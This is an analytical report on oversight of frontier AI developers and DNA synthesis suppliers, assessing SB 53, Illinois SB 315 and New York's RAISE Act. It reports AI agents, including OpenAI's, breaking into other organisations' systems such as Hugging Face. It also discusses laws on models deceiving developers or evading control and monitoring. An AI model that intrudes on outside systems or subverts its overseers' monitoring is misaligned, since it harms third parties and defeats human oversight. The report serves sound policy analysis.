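# How frontier AI and biotechnology companies are overseen, and whether it is enough

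## The companies, the kinds of rule and five tests of adequacy

Oversight of AI and biotechnology companies consists of the laws, funding conditions, industry standards and public commitments that let outsiders learn what a company does and whether it follows good practice.

The AI companies in this report are frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. Familiar examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

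In biotechnology, the companies that matter most are synthesis suppliers, which make DNA or RNA to order, resell it, or sell machines that make it. A customer uploads a genetic sequence and receives a vial some days later. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from a Washington think tank, counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that sell gene-length DNA, with a third in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union. Up to five times as many companies make oligonucleotides, short pieces that a laboratory can stitch together. Counting firms understates the US share of the business, because US companies hold 55% of the world market, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). Some laboratories also own benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA on site.

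Other relevant biotechnology firms include contract research organisations, which run experiments for paying clients, and automated laboratories, which do so with robots. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) announces a new programme at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity nonprofit, that covers both kinds of firm and the trade in live pathogens.

### Why the two industries belong together

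Anyone who wants a biological weapon needs both knowledge and material. An AI model can help with the knowledge by explaining a laboratory procedure or helping to plan one. Models trained on genomes can also propose new sequences, and researchers have used one of them, Evo 2, to design working viruses that infect bacteria. A sequence cannot infect anything until someone turns it into a molecule, usually by buying synthetic DNA.

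This has become very cheap. Microbiologists who built the poliovirus genome from scratch in 2002 spent $300,000, and the Institute for Progress estimates that the same genetic material costs under $1,000 today. In the paper, staff at Sentinel Bio and their research partners also looked at more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and judged none as promising. A DNA seller learns who is buying and exactly which sequence they want, while a pipette seller learns almost nothing about the buyer's intent. Sentinel Bio funds DNA security projects, so its staff have some stake in that ranking. They say the main way around checks on DNA orders is to modify a live pathogen one already holds, which doesn't require building a genome.

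How much AI helps an amateur is less settled. In the largest randomized trial so far, run by Active Site and partly funded by Sentinel Bio, 153 biology novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, some with access to large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and some without. The models, from mid-2025, gave no substantial advantage on the full set of tasks that building a virus requires, though the novices who had them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' transcripts and concluded that the models did not help more because their advice was often wrong. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial is weak evidence about current systems, although a novice with correct instructions still has to carry them out.

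Tests done without a laboratory show the same pattern. SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates models for biological risk, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and found that it beat every expert human score on tests of biological knowledge. Its results on tasks where it had to act as an agent were strong but less conclusive.

### The open letter of June 2026

Leaders of both industries have signed an open letter to American legislators that makes this connection, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), organised by two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), the version in a biotechnology trade magazine, dates the letter's publication to late on 3 June.

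Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, all signed, but nobody from xAI did. Signatories from the synthesis suppliers included the chief executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, the chief technology officer of ATUM, and James Diggans, who chairs the board of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's voluntary screening group. David Baker, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, also signed.

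The signatories want the law to require:

- sequence screening, which means comparing each order with sequences of concern (stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins) before making it;
- customer screening, a check on who the buyer is and whether the buyer has a legitimate use;
- records of orders and sequences, so that investigators can trace a threat back to its source even where no single order looked alarming.

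They would extend the screening duty to makers of synthesis machines. They urge Congress to act in its current session and suggest that states consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines. In *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that one of the organisers hoped the letter would help a Senate bill advance. By 24 June, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) had cited the letter to the White House science office and warned that some suppliers may not screen customers thoroughly or keep records.

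The signatories call the evidence about present-day threats from AI "genuinely mixed" and add that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

The heads of the AI laboratories were, however, asking for a law to regulate another industry. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, considers it an advantage of screening that the burden falls mainly on synthesis suppliers and hardly affects model developers. So the letter is good evidence that AI developers see the link, but it is no evidence that they want comparable duties for themselves. The suppliers who signed have a commercial motive, because they already pay for screening and compete with firms that skip it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, where rules end up serving the firms they govern, among the risks of legislating. AEI finds that worry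 largely unpersuasive, since the market is fragmented and screening tools are cheap. In any case, the suppliers' motive does not make their request a bad one, because a firm that pays for everyone's safety can fairly complain about a rival that doesn't.

### Four kinds of rule

Rules differ in what can happen to a company that ignores them.

A voluntary guideline is advice from a government or trade body that a company may ignore without having to explain why. A public promise comes from the company itself and is a little harder to drop quietly, because outsiders can compare it with what the company later does. For example, when xAI reported that its Grok 4.6 model had become materially better at biological work, it promised "wider, more ambitious testing" of its models. Because xAI made this promise itself, it can also change it.

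A condition of government funding is a rule that recipients accept in exchange for the money. It can also affect companies abroad. The Institute for Progress describes a German supplier that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. But a funding condition gives the government no leverage over a company that neither wants the money nor sells to anyone who does.

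A statute binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it, until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. Its effect therefore depends on whom it covers. Since 1989 it has been a crime in the United States, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts. That law targets would-be attackers and does not require companies that sell DNA to check their orders.

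The same practice can take several of these forms over time. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American DNA screening from a government "best practice" in 2010, through industry standards, to a funding requirement under a 2023 executive order. Another executive order overrode that requirement in 2025. This did not require a vote in Congress because Congress had not voted for any of these measures.

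### Who does the checking

Even a statute achieves little if nobody would notice a breach. There are four common ways to check whether a company does what it should, and people often use the terms for them loosely.

Self-attestation is a company's own statement that it follows a standard. Under the American funding rule of 2024, suppliers attested that they screened, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* helped federally funded buyers find them. AI developers also self-attest. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it believes the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model are sufficient for release under its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework OpenAI wrote to set out how it assesses and limits severe risks.

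Testing means trying out the product and recording what happens. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 this way. Its staff had access to two versions of the model from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filters off. They could learn a lot about the knowledge those two versions contained, but little about whether OpenAI guarded the model properly or followed its own procedures. SecureBio publishes the principles it works by, which helps readers judge the results, but a tester of unreleased models still depends on the developer for access. A tester of synthesis suppliers can simply place an order. The Institute for Progress paper reports one such order, in which a supplier shipped a short fragment of the Ebola genome to a coworking office without asking any questions.

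An independent audit examines a company's conduct, much as an accountant checks a charity's ledgers and bank statements and then signs an opinion on them. The auditor compares what the company did with what its rules or promises require, and so needs access to records, staff and systems as well as the finished product. The usual weakness is that the company chooses and pays its own auditor.

Government inspection adds legal power. A health inspector can enter a restaurant kitchen without an appointment and close it if conditions are bad enough. An audit may examine the same things, but differs mainly in that it needs the restaurant's consent.

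### The five tests

Five tests bring these distinctions together.

| Test | Question | A pass | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whom does the rule bind? | Every company whose work could cause the harm | A company escapes through its size, its location or the source of its customers' money |
| Disclosure | What must a company reveal, and to whom? | Specific facts, by a deadline, to somebody who can act on them | The company decides what to reveal |
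| Verification | Who checks? | An outside body with access to the evidence | Self-attestation alone |
| Consequence | What follows a breach? | A penalty that hurts, and an authority able to impose it | Bad publicity at most |
| Upkeep | Who keeps the rule current? | A named body revises it on a schedule, and sooner if the technology jumps | The text stands still while the technology moves |

Some of these tests, such as coverage, are harder to apply than they look. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, estimates that members of the synthesis consortium hold 80% of the world market, so about one order in five likely goes unscreened. But a malicious buyer can choose where to order, and the remaining fifth of the market may consist of a great many small companies. ChinaTalk argues that a single lax supplier can defeat the whole system. The Institute for Progress disagrees,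 arguing that attackers who cannot tell which suppliers screen must risk an investigation with every order, and that some will not try. In the institute's model, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, protection improves quickly once 50–60% of suppliers screen, and 80% is a sensible target. However, the model is the work of advocates, and its result depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen. If a rule exempts a class of companies that anyone can identify, that uncertainty disappears, along with most of the case for tolerating gaps.

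Naming the synthesis suppliers that screen helps them commercially, but it also shows an attacker which suppliers to avoid. A supplier may therefore pass the disclosure test by telling a government agency things that the public never sees. Frontier developers also have information they should keep secret, such as the details of a security flaw, but a list of the developers that test their models would be much less useful to an attacker.

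Upkeep tends to get the least attention. On 2 October, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that suppliers had eleven days before a federal standard expanded from covering sequences that resemble listed ones to also covering sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. The government had promised to issue compliance guidance before that deadline but had not yet done so. Monrad and colleagues published their strategy for DNA security in June 2026, and by November they reported that new methods of assembling genomes from short pieces had made gene-length screening insufficient on its own.

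A rule can do well on four of the tests and still leave a company without oversight. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes one example, the policy on synthetic DNA that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Suppliers that want the business of federally funded researchers must report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, and a federal agency will test their screening. Violators can lose eligibility for federal money for up to five years. The policy also calls for a review at least every four years, which is slow for this field but does set a deadline. A supplier that sells only to privately funded laboratories, however, has no duty under the policy to screen orders, keep records or submit to tests, and NTI points out that it has little reason to bear the cost voluntarily.

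## California's SB 53: what AI developers must publish and report

California was the first American state to pass a law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but most people call it SB 53, its bill number. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8, and the act came into force in January 2026.

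Before SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious frontier AI bill from the 2024 session, and then asked a group of experts for an alternative. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 puts the group's recommendations into law. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

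### Who has to comply

SB 53 sets two thresholds, according to the unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins to train a model that will use more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

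Most of the important duties apply only to large developers. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would be exempt, however capable its model. Legislators acknowledged in the act's opening findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that California may then need another law.

| Duty | Who owes it | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
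| Safety framework | Large developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report with basic facts about a model | All frontier developers | By the day of release | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments in that report | Large developers | By the day of release | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
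| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Warning of imminent danger to life from such an incident | All frontier developers | 24 hours after discovery | Police or another suitable authority |
| Anonymous internal channel for safety staff | Large developers | Always open, with monthly updates to the person who reported | The company, including its officers and directors |

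### What the public sees

The central document is the safety framework. A large developer must write one, publish it and then follow it. It has to describe how the company:

- decides which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, assesses its models for them and reduces the risk;
- reviews that work before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- uses outside assessors, and takes account of national, international and industry standards;
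- protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering;
- identifies critical safety incidents and responds to them;
- manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight;
- makes sure that staff carry all this out, and keeps the framework up to date.

The company decides what to write under each heading. For instance, it must describe its approach to outside assessment but doesn't have to hire an assessor. It must also define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which it can set at any level. No state agency approves the framework. The company can change it at any time, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

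The transparency report covers a particular model. Every frontier developer must give the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. It can put this in a system card, the document that developers already tend to publish with a new model.

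A developer must publish this report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to third parties for something other than development or evaluation. It does not have to publish one for a model that only its own staff use, even if that is its most capable model.

Developers may redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, but they don't have to send it to anyone.

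### What only the state sees

Large developers send a separate summary covering models in internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency. The agency must give access only to staff who need the information. These summaries, incident reports and whistleblower reports are all exempt from the state's public records law.

An incident report can be brief. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model.

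The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly may never discover an incident to report. By late August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI had asked California to close this gap by making SB 53 require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the monitoring would look for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

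A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had proposed in a letter to California that the state treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final statute gives developers much less. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's incident-reporting rules, but only if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this route and then falls short of the federal standard also violates California's act.

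### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition has several elements, and a risk has to meet all of them.

- **Likelihood:** the risk is foreseeable and material.
- **Cause:** the developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, would materially contribute to the harm.
- **Scale:** a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property.
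- **Conduct:** the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

Property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count. The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

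The words "single incident" may exclude harm spread across many incidents. If a model ran a thousand separate frauds that cost the victims $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but it's not clear that they would meet the definition.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

A developer has to report any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
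2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Under this definition, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell California about the theft unless somebody was hurt. A model escaping its developer's control and wiping a company's records would not count as a loss of control incident either, because nobody would have suffered bodily injury.

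Deception is the only reporting ground that doesn't require harm, and it is also the vaguest. The statute gives no test for whether a deception has "materially increased" a risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage, and the developer judges this first. This became a practical problem in 2026, when AI agents from more than one company broke into other organisations' systems.

### Protection for staff

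Some employees are among the people best placed to notice when their company makes a false statement. Under SB 53, frontier developers may not stop "covered employees" from raising concerns or punish them for doing so. These are employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

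A covered employee can report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to investigate or fix it. The list doesn't include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act.

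This part of the act defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly. The definition covers general-purpose models below the 10^26 threshold, and it includes theft of weights that damages property without injuring anyone. The broader definition mainly affects which employees qualify for protection and doesn't add to what the company must report.

The remedies are fairly strong. An employee can sue, ask for an injunction that stays in force during an appeal, and recover legal fees after winning. Once the employee shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to the punishment, the company must meet a much higher standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway.

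### Who can enforce the rest

Only the attorney general can sue for the act's penalties, except under the whistleblower provisions. A court can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own framework. This fine applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't face the fine.

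Campaigners who want to sue an AI company therefore need another statute. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) invokes California's general law on business conduct. The plaintiffs want a court to halt the development of frontier AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). This is far more than anyone could ask for under SB 53.

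### The first year

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has opened a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports in confidence. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page that links to the portal, gives no count of the reports received. From January 2027, the act requires Cal OES to send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, and the attorney general to do the same for whistleblower reports.

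Whether anyone holds a company to its framework is a better measure of SB 53's effect than the number of frameworks published. The major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature noted when it passed the act. Missing frameworks would also be hard to count, because SB 53, unlike some other state laws, has no public register of the companies it covers, and outsiders can't easily look up a company's training compute. Someone tried to hold a company to its framework within six weeks.

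#### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53.

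OpenAI denied the claim, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. It conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

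The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the relevant documents and didn't think the wording was ambiguous.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the model appears to have become public since, so it is unclear how a court would read the framework. If a court sided with the Midas Project, OpenAI might be liable even if it had acted in good faith. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its own framework.

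Publication clearly helped in this episode, because an outside group could compare a release with a written commitment within days and name the law that OpenAI would have broken. But OpenAI wrote the commitment, explained what it meant and ran the tests used to decide whether it applied.

#### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta has since opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His office announced a subpoena in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and said that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

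Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, which the nonprofits also used. Press accounts don't mention a claim under SB 53, although the complaint may include claims that the press didn't report.

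These older laws offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also alleges OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with his office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

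Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office also says it can't tell how large the problem is, because OpenAI has not answered "detailed questions" about the attacks. If that is right, nearly a year of mandatory disclosure and a subpoena did not give the attorney general a full picture of one company's incidents.

### The Carnegie report

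Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), who want to see SB 53 carried out well, give the most detailed defence of it in *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 10 November. They start from the dilemma that regulating AI too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies have much of the expertise, they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims.

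The report treats the act as a first step. Its authors argue that some early decisions will shape how California manages AI risk for years, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents. They make three broad recommendations:

- California should strengthen the organisations and methods available for evaluating models.
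- It should make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.
- It should prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and may then improve very quickly.

The recommendation on incidents addresses a weakness in the statute, since much can go wrong without anyone suffering bodily injury. Recursive self-improvement is a harder problem for SB 53 because it would happen inside a company, possibly with unreleased models. The public would get no transparency report on those models, and the state would get the company's own summary.

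Singer and colleagues are less convincing when they say the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. The act tells the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but doesn't give it power to enter a laboratory, demand the records behind a summary or test a model. Most verification still depends on institutions that California has yet to build.

Several contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in the law. One member of the writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, while a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. They moved after working on the report, so this calls for only some care with its conclusions. The report's claim that SB 53 matters outside California is easy to accept, because New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks.

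### Does the law check safety or only publication?

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low minimum standard. A company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its own choosing, be honest about it and follow it, and it can change the plan as needed.

The statute supports his view. The legislature wrote in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it didn't impose a duty of care. A company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, although it can face a fine if it promises careful tests and skips them.

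Defenders of the law can fairly answer that honesty is worth enforcing. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked mostly embarrassment. Now the attorney general can sue it, and staff who know whether its statements are true are legally protected when they report a lie. Legislators also didn't have to define a safe frontier model. A good definition would have been very hard to write in 2025 and might already be out of date.

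This defence works only if frameworks are specific enough for a violation to be clear. An outsider can check a promise such as "We will not release a model that scores above 60% on this test without these four safeguards", but a company could hardly violate "We will apply appropriate safeguards." SB 53 rewards vague commitments because it makes companies liable for breaking their promises but sets no minimum for what they promise. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about this kind of unclear wording, in a framework from one of the better-resourced developers. Until California sets a minimum level of detail, the critics have the stronger argument.

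### SB 53 on the five tests

**SB 53 partly passes on coverage.** Its compute threshold targets the most capable general models, but its revenue threshold exempts some of their developers from the most important duties. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, or where federal law overrides it. The Trump administration has tried to bring about such an override.

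SB 53 earns a partial pass on disclosure. It sets deadlines and names an agency to receive reports, but companies choose how much substance to put in their frameworks, and the law's definition of an incident leaves out many events that a government would want to know about.

SB 53 fails on verification. It requires no independent audit, although some other state laws do, so the public and the Office of Emergency Services both depend on what the company writes. Whistleblowers and the attorney general's subpoena power help. Attorney General Bonta's office has also been building up its AI expertise, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian account of an interview he gave to Reuters. These checks mostly start after someone suspects a problem.

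**SB 53 weakly passes the test of consequence.** An authority can impose a penalty and has shown that it is willing to sue an AI company, but the penalty is small. The maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The act doesn't explain how to count violations, so a long breach might cost $1 million or many times that.

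SB 53 only partly provides for keeping its definitions up to date. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but only the legislature can make the changes. The department isn't required to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which probably needs revision most.

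## State laws on registration and independent audits of AI developers

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire independent auditors, while California's SB 53 relies on what developers write about themselves. The Illinois requirement comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, which became law in early July 2026. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. California and New York law contain no similar audit requirement, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins. Advocates pushed for audits in both states but failed, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026).

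Much of the rest of SB 315 copies SB 53, including the definition of a critical safety incident, the topics for a safety framework, and the thresholds, such as $500 million in revenue for a large developer.

### What an Illinois audit involves

Every large frontier developer must hire an auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

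The auditor must judge whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section of the act that covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and false statements. That section also requires a company to follow its own framework, so the auditor must compare the company's conduct with its promises. Such an audit could have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project had to rely on published documents, but an auditor could have asked OpenAI for the proxy tests it used to rule out long-range autonomy.

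However, the auditor has to accept the framework as the company wrote it. Like California, Illinois sets no minimum requirements for a framework's content, so a vague framework will probably pass more easily than a specific one.

Incident reporting falls under a different section, so a developer could hide an incident from the state and still receive a clean audit. The auditor might find the incident anyway, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to such events. However, the act's rules on federal substitutes seem to imply that Illinois audits do cover incident reporting, so a court may have to decide whether they do.

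The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In finance that phrase refers to a detailed body of rules, but frontier AI has no equivalent yet. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* names only one generally recognised framework for AI risk, a voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023. (The coalition campaigns for such audits and offered input on the wording of the Illinois bill.) The first auditors will therefore have to decide largely for themselves how much evidence is enough.

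The company must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. It may require them to read the material on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. Some of these restrictions are sensible when the documents describe security flaws, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests on the model itself, so auditors may have to negotiate for these.

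#### Independence and publication

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make the fee depend on the result. But the act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether an auditor who also sells the developer consulting services would have one. The act also doesn't limit how many years a developer can use the same auditor, or stop the lead auditor from taking a job at the developer a month after the audit. The audit report must, however, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

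It must also explain any material deviation from the rules, describe the auditor's methods, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have the power to do their jobs.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions there too, so the developer can withhold from the state what it withholds from the public. The attorney general might still obtain the full text in an investigation. SB 315 therefore does better than SB 53 on the verification test, but passes only in part.

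The penalties are small. A court can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the framework. If an audit of a frontier developer costs more than $1 million, skipping the first one could be cheaper than paying for it, leaving aside any harm to the developer's reputation.

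### The registers in New York and Illinois

The original version of New York's law was stricter. It required annual safety reviews and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million after that, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not require audits and caps the fines at $1 million and $3 million.

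Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely resembles SB 53 but adds a register and an office to run it.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives:

- the company's names and its offices in the state;
- its owners, down to a 5% stake if the company is private, or 50% if its shares trade publicly;
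- three people whom officials can contact.

Illinois has an almost identical requirement, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York requires a new statement every two years and Illinois every year, or sooner if the facts change. Both states charge the developers for the cost of running the system.

Illinois will also publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can look up who has accepted that the law applies to them, which they can't do under SB 53. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

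An Illinois developer that files a true statement and pays its share can operate however dangerous its model may be, so registration is not a licence. The registers could still become more useful, because the agencies in both states decide what information the form requires. They could, for example, ask about models in training, although neither law specifically tells them to.

New York's new office sits inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. It receives incident reports and the summaries of risks from internal use, and from January 2028 it must publish an annual report recommending changes to the law. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it can also make its own rules. This power gives New York the strongest case for passing the upkeep test, since officials in California and Illinois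 can mostly only recommend that their legislatures change the law.

California and Illinois ask a developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" each topic, while New York asks for a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each one. New York's attorney general could use that wording against a vague framework, if a court agrees that it sets a higher standard. But New York's RAISE Act has no section protecting whistleblowers, whereas Illinois protects them much as California does and lets safety staff report through the Illinois attorney general's workplace hotline.

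### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California adopted rules for AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one.

SB 813 introduces "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks (the bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces the final text in *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for recognising these auditors and procedures for revoking that recognition, for instance after a misrepresentation or a lapse in cybersecurity. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The auditors may charge the companies they assess at market rates, but can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

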